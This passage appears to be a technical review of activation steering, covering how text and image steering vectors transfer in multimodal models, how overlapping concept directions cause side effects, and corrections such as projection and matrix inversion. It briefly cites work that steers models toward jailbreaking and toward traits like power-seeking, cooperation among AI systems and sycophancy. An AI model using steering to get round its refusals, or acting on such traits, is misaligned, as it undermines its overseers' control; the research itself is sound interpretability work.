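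They then added each vector to the tokens of both modalities as the model generated them. An AI judge compared each result with the unsteered one and decided which showed more of the concept. Recovery is the success of the vector from the other modality divided by the success of the vector from the same modality, so 1 means that the transferred vector works equally well. These are the results for the middle layers of UniAR:

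| Concept | Cosine of text and image vectors | Recovery, text vector in images | Recovery, image vector in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (blue or red) | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Emotion (sad or happy) | 0.47 | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Age (young or old) | 0.31 | 1.29 | 0.74 |
| Cleanness (clean or dirty) | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Chaos (peaceful or chaotic) | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Depth (far or near) | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
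| Size (small or large) | −0.02 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| Position (left or right) | −0.02 | 0.07 | Not measurable |

Five concepts have clearly similar directions in text and images, even though the model represents text and images in widely separated regions (the modality gap). The average happy image was 53 times closer to the average sad image than to the average happy sentence. Even so, the direction from sad to happy is partly similar in images and text.

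In Emu3.5, the cosines in the same layers were between −0.02 and 0.09 for every concept except colour, which reached 0.19. Liquid was similar, with 0.36 for colour and at most 0.08 for the rest. UniAR may differ because its image tokens come from an encoder trained to match language, while Emu3.5 and Liquid use tokens designed to reconstruct pixels.

Text vectors nevertheless steered images in Emu3.5 with an average recovery of 1.23 in the middle layers. This figure is high partly because Emu3.5's own image vectors, the standard of comparison, had a success score of only 0.44, compared with 0.83 in UniAR. A text vector could therefore outperform them without being especially good.

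Across all three models, the cosine had a moderate rank correlation of 0.38 with recovery. This figure comes from 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, which are not independent because they cover only seven concepts. Position was excluded because it hardly steered at all. For text vectors in images, the correlation was 0.76 in UniAR, −0.12 in Liquid and −0.27 in Emu3.5. Zeng and colleagues point out that it was positive where the same-modality vectors worked best, which makes recovery more reliable there. But when they used the transferred vector's own success instead of recovery, only the correlation for text vectors in UniAR's images was clearly different from zero.

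### How can a vector transfer when the cosine is near zero?

The most striking case is depth in UniAR, where the text and image vectors are nearly orthogonal but work almost equally well in both modalities.

The small component that the text and image vectors share cannot explain this. The researchers steered images with text vectors up to 15 units long and image vectors up to 10 units long. At a cosine of 0.03, the longest text vector has a component of only 0.45 units in the image vector's direction, less than a twentieth of the length of the longest image vector.

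Two orthogonal vectors can still have the same effect if later layers respond to both. For example, if the readout direction for "near" is (1, 1), the text vector (1, 0) and the image vector (0, 1) each raise the reading by 1, even though their cosine is 0. Work on other models makes a shared readout plausible. Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, gave three models the same questions with either audio or images. In the last layer, one linear probe recovered the model's answer at least 94% of the time across both modalities, using directions nearly orthogonal to the one that separates audio from images.

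However, when Zeng and colleagues steered text with averages of text and image vectors, the results were no better than with the text vector alone. This simple account predicts an improvement, because the average of the two vectors, rescaled to length 1, should raise the reading by 1.41. The scores may have been close to their ceiling, or the vectors may affect the model in different ways. For example, a text vector added to image tokens might act like an extra word in the prompt, which the model follows as it generates the rest of the image.

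Cosine similarity also cannot explain why transfer often works better one way than the other, because the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order. The text vector for size worked fairly well in images, but the image vector for size hardly worked in text. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence that a text vector will fail on images.

Successful transfer does not show that the two modalities share exactly the same concept. A vector for formal language made UniAR draw people in suits. A vector from English to French added mansard roofs and vintage cars to the pictures and made people look more feminine. The judge checked only for the intended concept, so the recovery scores do not account for such side effects.

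### Text vectors in models that read images

Many VLMs that generate only text are built from a text-only language model, so another test is to extract a vector from the original language model and add it to the VLM. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on two sizes of Google's PaliGemma2 and on Idefics3, an open VLM, in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*.

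In their simplest example, they gave PaliGemma2 a plain yellow-orange image and added a "red" vector derived from text to the image tokens. As they increased the vector's strength, the model's most likely answer changed from yellow-orange to orange and then to red. The text direction for red therefore has roughly the right effect on image tokens, at least for this image.

Their accuracy tests are harder to interpret. The best vectors raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on questions about spatial relations (11 more correct answers out of 150) and by 3.3 points on counting (5 more out of 150). Better answers do not always mean that the text vector matches a visual direction, because the largest gain in the smaller PaliGemma2 came from steering the text tokens, while steering only the image tokens added at most 2.7 points.

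These vectors also represent spatial relations in general, not the difference between "left" and "right". They may make the model attend more to where things are. This would explain why they brought gains even though the left-right vectors in UniAR failed.

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026), in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, generated images from text vectors. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 and adjusted the pixels of a grey image until its activation at that layer had a high cosine similarity with the vector. They then asked GPT-5 what the image showed. If GPT-5 recognised Jupiter, the text vector must have contained usable information about Jupiter's appearance.

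At the first layer of the language model, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals, about half of the activities and 70% of the seasons when told the category. A random guess at the season would be right 25% of the time. Without being told the category, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. Some of the images contained written words, so part of the match may be between a word and a picture of that word.

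Earlier studies found alignment only in the middle and late layers. Some decoded image tokens with the model's output layer, which favours late layers. The early alignment is also less surprising because the image has already passed through a vision encoder before it reaches layer 1. In Gemma 3, that encoder is a version of SigLIP, which was trained to match images with captions.

The method shows that at least one image fits the text vector, but ordinary photographs of the same thing may not. Wybitul and colleagues tested this with photographs of apples and oranges. In the early and late layers, each word's vector was more similar to photographs of the fruit it named than to photographs of the other fruit. In the middle layers, both vectors were more similar to random noise than to any of the photographs, and the method for generating images also failed there. InternVL3 did not have this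 problem in its middle layers. Text and image directions can therefore be similar enough to distinguish apples from oranges without being the same.

### Can a linear map align vision and language?

*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) argues that no linear map can turn the image vector of every concept into its text vector, because image and text data contain different information. For example, two photographs of small birds on branches had nearly identical captions (a cosine of 0.97), but a vision model gave the photographs very different vectors (−0.06).

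They offer two measurements as evidence. The first compares the similarity between pairs of images with the similarity between their captions. The typical discrepancy between a vision model and a text model was 3.3 times that between two text models, but the discrepancy between two vision models, DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder, was 10.9 times as large. The measure uses raw cosines, so it probably reflects how narrow a cone each model's embeddings occupy more than the difference between vision and language. A difference in similarities would also rule out only linear maps that preserve lengths and angles.

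The second measurement uses analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text models rank the right answer in their top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models do so less than 45% of the time. Gideoni and colleagues prove that an exact linear map from image vectors to text vectors exists only if every exact linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the text vectors. They conclude from the analogy results that no such map can exist.

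This conclusion does not follow, because the analogies hold only approximately. The test contains 746 concepts, and many vision models have at least 768 dimensions. In such a space, 746 vectors are normally linearly independent, so a linear map can send each one to any chosen vector. That map would only memorise the list, so it needs to be tested on concepts outside its training data.

Gideoni and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from a direct test. They built a version of LLaVA on a vision encoder trained only on images, and removed concepts such as pizza and umbrella from the image-text training data. Although the encoder and the language model had each learned these concepts separately, the combined model recognised them only 21.5% of the time, compared with 87.3% when the image-text data included them.

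This is compatible with the successful transfer in UniAR and the early alignment in Gemma 3, because Gideoni and colleagues asked whether vision and language match before joint training, while the other studies examined models after it. Training on pairs of images and text can create a match. Gideoni and colleagues also accept that partial alignment is likely, which is consistent with the cosines of about 0.5 in CLIP-type models.

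Their result suggests that models learn much of the match between text and image directions separately for each concept. A text vector for "red" or "happy" has a good chance of working on images because paired training data contains many examples of these concepts. When a concept rarely appears in such data, researchers have more reason to extract its vector from images.

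## What does overlap between directions do to steering?

A steering vector for "red" would be of limited use if adding it to the model's representation of an image also made the model rate every object as less round. Whether this happens depends on how later layers extract roundness, so it cannot be determined from the angle between the "red" and "round" steering vectors alone.

### The side-effect formula

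Suppose that a later layer reads concept B from an activation *h* as the dot product *r*_B · *h*, where *r*_B is the readout direction for B. Steering concept A replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*_A, so the reading of B becomes

*r*_B · (*h* + α*v*_A) = *r*_B · *h* + α(*r*_B · *v*_A)

The side effect on B is the last term, which is α times the dot product of A's steering vector with B's readout direction. B's own steering vector does not appear in the formula. In the theorem on separable concepts, this dot product is 0.

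Two steering vectors can therefore overlap without side effects. In the earlier example, the vectors for "red" and "round" had a cosine of −0.6, but adding either vector left the reading for the other concept unchanged because each vector was orthogonal to the other concept's readout direction.

Orthogonal steering vectors can also have side effects. Let the steering vectors for concepts A and B be *v*_A = (1, 0) and *v*_B = (0, 1), and let their readout directions be *r*_A = (1, 0) and *r*_B = (0.5, 1). Adding *v*_A raises the reading of B by 0.5, but adding *v*_B doesn't change the reading of A. A model could learn readouts like these if it used skis (A) as evidence of snow (B). The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't capture this one-sided effect.

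The cosine also depends on parts of a steering vector that may have no effect on later layers. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding random orthogonal directions to vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment barely changed their effect on two language models. This follows from the formula, because a random direction has a dot product near 0 with any particular readout. If we add a different random vector of length 1 to the "red" and "round" vectors, their cosine changes from −0.6 to about −0.3, but steering works as before.

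### When steering and readout directions coincide

The angle between steering vectors matters directly if each concept's readout direction is the same as its steering vector. For vectors of length 1, the side effect is then α times their cosine. At a cosine of −0.33, steering has these effects:

| Units along A | Units along B | Change in reading of A | Change in reading of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +3 | −0.99 |
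| 3 | 3 | +2.01 | +2.01 |
| 3 | −3 | +3.99 | −3.99 |

Steering towards both concepts reduces the intended effect on each by a third, while steering towards one and away from the other increases it by a third. This partial, predictable interference could weaken a joint improvement, but it would not by itself produce the loss of accuracy that Zhou found with the union of two feature sets.

How similar the two directions are depends on what we mean by the readout. If it is a probe, they can be very similar. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared differences of means with probe weights in two language models. The average cosine between them was 0.94 to 0.99 for compassion in both models and for honesty in the Llama model, and 0.80 for honesty in the Qwen model.

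A model's own readout direction for a concept can be very different from the concept vector. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, estimated the readout direction of a concept's name, which is the direction that most increases a language model's score for that name. In two DeepSeek reasoning models, the concept vectors of emotions, computed as differences of means, had average cosines of 0.06 and 0.09 with the readout directions of their names. For mathematical concepts, the median cosines were 0.02 and 0.01.

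A concept vector whose cosine with the readout direction for the concept's name is 0.01 to 0.02 must be 50 to 100 times as long as that direction to raise the name's score by the same amount. Gangloff found that the text becomes incoherent at much shorter lengths. Among 48 mathematical concepts, vectors with larger cosines tended to raise the name's score more, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.85. A concept can also affect a text in ways other than through its name, but steering these models with mathematical vectors had little effect on the text's content either.

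### How small overlaps accumulate

For many concepts, we can collect the dot products in a matrix *S*, where the entry *Sᵢⱼ* = *vᵢ* · *rⱼ* is the effect of one unit of steering vector *i* on the reading of concept *j*. If we add *aᵢ* units of each vector, the reading of concept *j* changes by

Δ*ⱼ* = *a*₁*S*₁*ⱼ* + *a*₂*S*₂*ⱼ* + …

The diagonal entries of *S* are the intended effects and the rest are side effects. Suppose we steer 100 concepts by one unit each, and each has a side effect of size 0.02 on the same other concept. If all the side effects have the same sign, they add up to a total of size 2, twice the effect of steering that concept directly by one unit. If their signs are random, they largely cancel, and the total is typically about √100 × 0.02 = 0.2 in size.

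Negative overlaps can also cancel the intended effects. If *n* steering vectors of length 1 are also used as readouts and every pair has a cosine of −⅓, steering by one unit along each vector changes each reading by 1 − (*n* − 1)/3. The change is 0.67 for two vectors, 0.33 for three and 0 for four. Four centred class directions of equal length cancel in this way because they sum to zero.

Overlaps can even add up to reverse the effect of steering. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) compares a language model's directions for five personality traits. Neuroticism has a cosine of −0.55 with agreeableness, −0.41 with conscientiousness, −0.46 with extraversion and −0.48 with openness. If these directions were also the readouts, raising the other four traits by one unit each would lower neuroticism by 1.9. Steering neuroticism up by one unit at the same time would still leave it 0.9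 lower, although no single overlap is strong enough to reverse that increase.

On this account, nearly orthogonal vectors should combine well if they match their readouts. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, combined approximately orthogonal vectors for language, conciseness and jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse). Pairs worked together when the researchers added each vector at its own best layer, but all three together worked only partly. Overlap is unlikely to explain the partial failure, since the vectors had so little of it.

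### How well does the formula predict side effects?

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured a matrix like *S* for 67 behaviours in three language models. They steered each behaviour at five strengths, and another model scored every answer for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between a third and a half of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths. Random steering vectors changed the scores by about 0.007.

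Many of the side effects were asymmetric. When two behaviours significantly affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26% of cases. In the smallest model, for example, steering towards thoroughness made answers disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made them less thorough. The cosine between two directions is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't correctly predict the signs of both effects when they are opposite.

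The researchers then tried to predict the side effects without steering. They trained probes as readouts a few layers after the steering layer and estimated a matrix *W* that describes how activations change between the two layers. The predicted side effect is (*Wvᵢ*) · *rⱼ*. This equals *vᵢ* · (*W*ᵀ*rⱼ*), so it is the side-effect formula with the readout direction mapped back to the steering layer. The table shows the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured side effects of new steering vectors.

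| Prediction | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the two steering vectors | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Dot product with the readout, without *W* | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Dot product with the readout, with *W* | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Second half of the measurements | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The formula predicts side effects better than the cosine does, but it leaves most of the reproducible variation unexplained. Replacing *Wvᵢ* with the actual change in activations improved the predictions only slightly, so Ong and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the probes. A linear probe may poorly approximate how a model turns activations into a long answer.

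Their matrix also suggests that side effects often accumulate. A single pattern, ranging from short answers to elaborate ones, explained about 64% of the variation in the matrix. Steering vectors that all make answers longer will therefore tend to push many other behaviours the same way, so their side effects will not cancel as random ones would.

### What the linear account leaves out

Normalisation causes side effects even when every relevant dot product is 0, because it rescales the whole activation to a fixed length. Suppose the activation has length 1 and we add an orthogonal vector of length 0.55. The new length is √(1 + 0.55²) ≈ 1.14, so after normalisation every other reading is 12% smaller. If the added vector has length 1, the other readings shrink by 29%. The intended effect also levels off. If the added vector has length α, a reading that starts at 0 along its direction becomes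 α/√(1 + α²), which never exceeds 1.

Later nonlinear steps can also make two vectors interact, whatever the angle between them. For example, suppose a neuron adds the readings of A and B and outputs only the amount by which their sum exceeds 1. If both readings start at 0, raising either one by 0.8 leaves the output at 0, but raising both by 0.8 gives an output of 0.6. Below the threshold, small changes in either reading don't affect the output, so the readout direction depends on the activation and the side-effect formula is a local approximation. Ong and colleagues found only minor departures from a straight line within the range of strengths that produced coherent text, so the approximation can be reasonable for one vector at a time.

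Outside that range, the activation may be unlike any the model produced in training. In the larger of Gangloff's models, mathematical vectors had the intended effect on the readings only when they were between 0.15 and 0.55 times as long as a typical activation. Beyond this, the readings stopped following the steering direction and the text became incoherent.

Combining vectors makes this limit easier to reach. Sixteen orthogonal vectors of length 0.15 have a sum of length 0.6, which is outside the range even though each vector alone is at its lower end. Positive overlap makes the sum longer and negative overlap makes it shorter, so in this respect anti-aligned vectors are safer to combine than orthogonal ones.

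### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

The same steering vector can work on one prompt and fail on another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to overlapping concept directions. Its hypothesis keeps linear concept directions but drops orthogonality, which the paper regards as part of the linear representation hypothesis.

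The central axis of the cylinder is the difference between two activations for the same prompt, one for the model's ordinary answer and one for an answer that expresses the target concept. This difference is a sum of contributions from several concepts, and the parts of those contributions perpendicular to the axis must cancel. In two dimensions, for example, the target concept might contribute (0.7, 0.5) and another concept (0.3, −0.5). Their sum is (1, 0), so the axis is horizontal.

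A steering vector averaged over many prompts rarely points exactly along the axis for a particular prompt. In the example, the vectors (1, 0.3) and (1, −0.3) both have a cosine of 0.96 with the axis, but the first leans towards the target concept and the second towards the other one. According to the hypothesis, the first should produce the target concept more readily.

With more dimensions, many directions lie at right angles to the axis. Gao and colleagues summarise them with a two-dimensional "normal plane" and call the parts of it that favour the target concept "sensitive sectors". They argue that one can estimate the size of a steering vector's component in this plane but cannot reliably tell which sector it falls in.

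The argument about the sectors relies on superposition. With more concepts than dimensions, different combinations of concepts can produce the same axis. For example, the difference (0.6, 0.8) could be one unit of a concept in that direction, or 0.6 units of (1, 0) plus 0.8 units of (0, 1). The axis and the steering vector therefore do not contain enough information to predict the effect of steering. Steering is still not inherently unpredictable, because someone with access to the model can measure how its output responds to a small step in any direction.

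The proof that the size is predictable is weaker because it uses the length of the whole sideways component in place of the length of its part in the plane. The component is at least as long as that part, but it can be long even when the part is 0.

Gao and colleagues looked for the cylinder by optimising 20 steering vectors of increasing length for each prompt. They optimised each vector to make a target answer more likely and the original answer less likely. They took the direction in which the 20 vectors varied most as the axis, and used the next two directions to define the plane. In Gemma-2B, these three directions explained 95% of the variation between the vectors. Much of this could come from the method, because all 20 vectors began as multiples of the same difference vector and so lay on a single line before optimisation.

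When the researchers moved around the plane, the loss (a measure of how far the model was from the target answer) varied by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.07 for random directions. However, the ordinary linear account also predicts sectors that help and sectors that hinder. For a small step in a plane, the change in a linear reading is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the step and the best direction in the plane, so half the plane helps and half hinders. The effect is smaller in a random plane because such a plane contains little of the readout direction. The variation around the plane was also less than a tenth of the 6.05 variation along the axis.

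Gao and colleagues tested three further predictions on 100 concepts, in Gemma-2B, LLaMA-2 and a larger Qwen2.5 model:

- **The sideways component speeds up both success and collapse.** When they shrank this component, the target concept appeared only at higher strengths, and so did corrupted text. But shrinking it also shortens the whole vector, so the test does not separate the effect of direction from that of size.
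- **The angle to the axis predicts steerability.** They expected success to depend on a product of powers of the angle's sine and cosine, and found a single peak in the correlation, as predicted. The researchers chose the powers that fitted best, which makes this a lenient test.
- **Similar axes do not imply similar outcomes.** For pairs of prompts, the similarity of their axes had a correlation of only −0.03 with the difference in the strength they needed. This fits the hypothesis, but noisy estimates of the axes would give the same result.

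The experiments support the claim that steering depends on the prompt and on more than the angle to one direction. They are weaker evidence that overlap between known concepts is the reason, because Gao and colleagues never measured or varied it. Gao and colleagues call the hypothesis a conceptual framework, not a directly verifiable property. All the experiments used text-only language models.

### Can we tell in advance whether a vector will work?

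In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) ask whether the activations used to extract a vector reveal how well it will steer. They tested six models on 38 sets of text-only multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. Steerability was the rate at which the model's preference for the desired answer increased with steering strength. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

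SNR = ‖μ‖² / (total variance of positive examples + total variance of negative examples)

Here μ is the difference of means, which is also the steering vector. SNR correlated with steerability at 0.76 across the models. Part of this correlation may be automatic, since a longer μ raises the SNR and also makes each unit of steering strength a larger intervention. A second predictor avoids this problem by using only cosines. It measures how closely the differences between individual pairs of examples align with μ, and its correlations with steerability ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 in the six models.

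This is compatible with the unpredictability that Gao and colleagues describe, because they study single prompts, while Bhattarai and Alhanai average over whole sets of questions.

A synthetic experiment tested whether overlap between features makes a direction harder to recover. Each artificial activation was a sum

*x* = α*v*₀ + β₁*v*₁ + β₂*v*₂ + …

where *v*₀ is the target feature and the others are background features, of which only 20 to 120 were active at once. Positive examples had a larger α on average than negative ones. In 6,000 runs, the researchers varied the number of dimensions, the number of features and the largest overlap between them. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between μ and the true direction *v*₀, but −0.01 with the largest overlap.

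The background features were equally common in positive and negative examples, so their contributions tend to cancel in the difference of means, μ, whatever their angle with *v*₀. Overlap alone therefore does not distort μ. A feature does distort it when it co-occurs with the concept, as snow does in most pictures of skis.

The experiment has limited relevance to a cosine of −0.33 because it allowed overlaps only up to 0.24. More importantly, it included no later layers and no steering, so it shows that a vector can be extracted well despite overlap, but it did not test the side effects of adding one.

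### Evidence from vision-language models

Researchers have tested only a few of these predictions on images. The best-supported is that a single vector can change a visual concept, as in the successful colour swaps in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*. According to that paper, the swap by design disturbs unrelated information as little as possible. The side-effect formula gives a more exact condition. Swapping A for B changes the reading of a third concept C by

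(*h* · *v*_A) × (*v*_B − *v*_A) · *r*_C

This is 0 only if the activation has no component along *v*_A or both vectors have the same dot product with C's readout. The colour test did not measure this, because its only question was about the object's colour.

The most direct measurement of side effects comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*. They steered ten groups of SAE features in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, using 1,000 photographs. Steering added the intended concept to 71% of the descriptions and removed it from 40%. They also judged whether 20 unrelated concepts were present in the descriptions. Only 0.4% of these judgements changed when they added a concept and 0.3% when they removed one, compared with 0.2% and 0.1% when they steered random features.

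Side effects on unrelated concepts therefore seem to be rare, but the test could have missed many. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the unrelated concepts seldom appeared in the descriptions before steering, so steering had few chances to remove them. Checking only whether a concept is mentioned would also miss smaller changes like those Ong and colleagues measured. Without cosines or readout directions for the 20 concepts, we cannot tell whether overlap predicts the side effects that did occur.

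Zhou's union experiment is the closest test of accumulation in a VLM, but its two interventions differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of overlap. No published study seems to have compared side effects on image inputs with the dot products of steering vectors and readouts. None seems to have tested the Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis or the signal-to-noise ratio on image inputs either. No one has tested even the simplest prediction, that when two visual concepts have a cosine of −0.33, adding three units of one lowers the reading of the other by about one.

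## Can steering be corrected for overlapping directions?

If two steering vectors interfere, the simplest correction is to remove from one vector its component along the other. More complex corrections adjust how much of each vector to add, learn new directions, or use something other than a single direction for each concept. Because overlap can reflect a real relation between two concepts, making their vectors orthogonal may remove information the model uses.

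### Removing the shared component

Zhou proposes projection as a remedy for Qwen3-VL, under the name Orthogonalized Signal Projection, but reports no test of it. For vectors of length 1, it replaces *v*_B with

*v*_B′ = *v*_B − (*v*_A · *v*_B)*v*_A

At a cosine of −0.33, this equals *v*_B + 0.33*v*_A. Suppose each vector is also the readout direction for its concept. Plain addition then raises both readings by 0.67. With projection, A's reading rises by 1.00, but B's rises by only 0.56 because the extra 0.33 units of *v*_A lower it. Projecting *v*_A instead would swap these two increases.

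If the readouts differ from the steering vectors, projection can introduce a side effect. In the earlier example, the vectors for "red" and "round" had a cosine of −0.6, yet adding one unit of each raised both readings by 1. Projection changes the "round" vector from (−0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8), and adding both vectors then raises the reading for red by 1.6.

Projection could also make Zhou's union intervention more harmful if weakening the Pattern features harms the model. By the earlier estimate, the Global contribution is 2.09 times as long as the Pattern contribution. The printed formula subtracts half of each, and because they partly oppose each other, the activation falls along the Pattern direction by only about 0.16 times the length of the Pattern contribution. After projection, it would fall by 0.5 times that length.

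### Solving for the right amounts

A more general correction keeps the vectors and changes the amounts. Let *Sᵢⱼ* = *vᵢ* · *rⱼ*, as before, be the effect of one unit of vector *i* on the reading of concept *j*. If *tⱼ* is the change we want in concept *j*, we look for amounts *aᵢ* that satisfy

*a*₁*S*₁*ⱼ* + *a*₂*S*₂*ⱼ* + … = *tⱼ*

for every *j*. Inverting *S* gives the answer. For two vectors with a cosine of −0.33 that are also the readouts, 1.49 units of each raise both readings by 1. To raise only A, we add 1.12 units of *v*_A and 0.37 units of *v*_B, which cancels the side effect on B. The table compares the methods when the aim is to raise both readings by 1.

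| Method | Units of *v*_A | Units of *v*_B | Reading of A | Reading of B | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1 | 1 | +0.67 | +0.67 | 1.16 |
| Projection | 1.33 | 1 | +1.00 | +0.56 | 1.38 |
| Solving for the amounts | 1.49 | 1.49 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 1.73 |

The exact solution needs the longest vector, so it is more likely to push the activation outside its normal range. It also requires the model's real readouts. For "red" and "round", the correct matrix gives one unit of each, but a researcher who treated the steering vectors as the readouts would calculate 2.5 units of each and overshoot both targets by 150%. Measured side effects, like those reported by Ong and colleagues, are therefore a better starting point than cosines.

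Inversion becomes unstable when two directions nearly coincide, because only the small difference between them can change one concept without the other. At a cosine of 0.99, raising A by 1 and leaving B unchanged requires adding 50.3 units of *v*_A and subtracting 49.7 units of *v*_B. If the true cosine is 0.98, these amounts raise A by 1.5 and lower B by 0.5, so an error of 0.01 in the cosine shifts each reading by 0.5.

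A common safeguard is to add a small constant to the diagonal of *S* before inverting it. With a constant of 0.1, the amounts shrink to 4.8 and −4.3, but A rises by 0.52 and B by 0.43. The calculation is stable because it no longer does much to separate the concepts.

Sometimes no solution exists. For example, four centred colour directions sum to zero, so if they also serve as the readouts, no combination can raise all four readings at once. This is reasonable for colours that exclude each other.

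### Tests in language models

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) tested a correction based on matrix inversion, mainly in the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2. The method expresses the part of an activation that the steering vectors can affect as a combination *z*₁*v*₁ + *z*₂*v*₂ + …, then sets each coefficient to a target value. Setting one coefficient leaves the others unchanged, so they can be set in any order. Adding a fixed amount to *z*₁ would be the same as adding that much of *v*₁, so the new coordinates alone do not change plain addition.

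The researchers steered pairs of traits such as seeking power and cooperating with other AI systems. For pairs with cosines of 0.62 to 0.87, they measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the steering strength of the other. The average standard deviation of that score fell from 1.51 with plain addition to 0.83 with the correction. The range over which they could steer the first trait roughly doubled.

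Much of this improvement seems to come from setting values instead of adding vectors. For seeking wealth and short-sightedness, whose vectors barely overlap (cosine 0.03), the variation fell by an even larger share, from 0.57 to 0.22 for wealth and from 0.32 to 0.10 for short-sightedness. Setting the two values one after the other, without the new coordinates, worked just as well for this pair. The inversion mainly helps by removing a dependence on order. In the strongly overlapping pairs, setting the values one after the other gave a variation of 0.98 for the trait set first and 0.36 for the trait set second.

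The correction did not remove the relation between warmth and sycophancy. The unsteered model scored 61.5% for warmth and 85% for sycophancy. When Ogasawara and colleagues steered it towards warmth and away from sycophancy, plain addition and the corrected method both reduced sycophancy to 51.5%, but warmth also fell, to 30% with plain addition and 43% with the correction. Their data contained almost no activations that were warm but not sycophantic, although they had designed the examples to isolate each trait. The new coordinates can specify that combination, but the model may rarely produce it.

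*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) controls the length of the change instead. It builds a subspace from all the steering vectors, leaving out directions that are nearly combinations of others, which avoids the instability described above. It then rotates the activation's component in this subspace towards a target without changing the component's length. The target is still a weighted sum of the original vectors, so overlap between them can still weaken the target. For example, the vectors for concise and expert tones have a cosine of −0.45 in one model.

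With three tones at once, the rotation method used by Ghasemi and colleagues received average ratings of 5.8, 5.6 and 5.7 out of 10 in three models, compared with 5.5, 5.6 and 5.7 for plain addition. Its advantage was much clearer with three personality traits, at 3.8, 3.2 and 3.8 compared with 2.3, 1.8 and 2.2. However, Ghasemi and colleagues rotated activations in every layer, while plain addition is usually applied to only a few. The choice of layers may matter as much as the angles, as Kang and colleagues also suggest.

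### Learning less overlapping directions

The corrections above take the concept directions as given, but some overlap comes from the examples researchers use to extract them. In the earlier example, the difference of means for skis was *skis* + 0.8 *snow*, even though the model's own directions were orthogonal.

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, address this with a joint regression. They label every image for 256 concepts and predict its embedding from all the labels at once. Each concept's direction is then the change associated with that concept while the other labels stay fixed. Pictures of snow without skis reveal the contribution of snow, so the regression can remove it from the direction for skis. If *Y* contains the labels and *Z* the embeddings of *n* images, both centred, the directions are the rows of

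*B* = (*Y*ᵀ*Y*/*n* + α*I*)⁻¹ *Y*ᵀ*Z*/*n*

The constant α makes this a ridge regression. It stabilises the inverse when two labels nearly always occur together, just like the constant on the diagonal of *S*.

The regression removes only the overlap that comes from co-occurring labels. To reduce the rest, Zhou and Gerych train small adapter networks that transform the embeddings of SigLIP 2. The training penalises squared cosines between concept directions while keeping images close to their captions. In the table, overlap is the root-mean-square cosine between different concepts. The retrieval test ranks 278 images by the sum of their readings for ten attributes and counts how often the correct image is in the top five.

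| Training of the adapters | Overlap | Retrieval by ten attributes | Retrieval between images and captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only, with differences of means | 0.171 | 57.2% | 96.8% |
| Penalty on differences of means | 0.124 | 62.0% | 96.8% |
| ConceptBasis | 0.057 | 72.8% | 96.7% |

Random directions in the adapters' 256 dimensions would have an overlap of 1/√256, or 0.063, so ConceptBasis reduces overlap to about the level of chance. But lower overlap does not always mean better combinations. Adapters trained directly on the retrieval task reached 82.2% with an overlap of 0.104. Making the directions exactly orthogonal without changing the embeddings gave a retrieval score of only 65.7%.

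However, ConceptBasis readings were less accurate than differences of means at detecting single concepts, scoring 0.868 compared with 0.907, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. In a difference of means, snow can count as evidence of skis, but ConceptBasis discards much of this evidence.

Zhou and Gerych merged synonyms such as "fuzzy", "furry" and "hairy" beforehand because the penalty would otherwise have pushed them apart. Their list still includes pairs like "fruit" and "edible", which overlap for a good reason, and the penalty applies to these too. The experiments tested retrieval, so they do not show that the new directions steer better. The adapters also produce a new embedding space, so using these directions to steer a model like Qwen3-VL would take further work.

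Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, change the directions without changing the model or its activations. They start with concept activation vectors, which are concept directions learned from labelled examples, and minimise

(error in fitting the concepts) + α‖*CC*ᵀ − *I*‖²

The rows of *C* are the concept vectors, so the entries of *CC*ᵀ are their dot products. The second term is 0 when the vectors all have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other.

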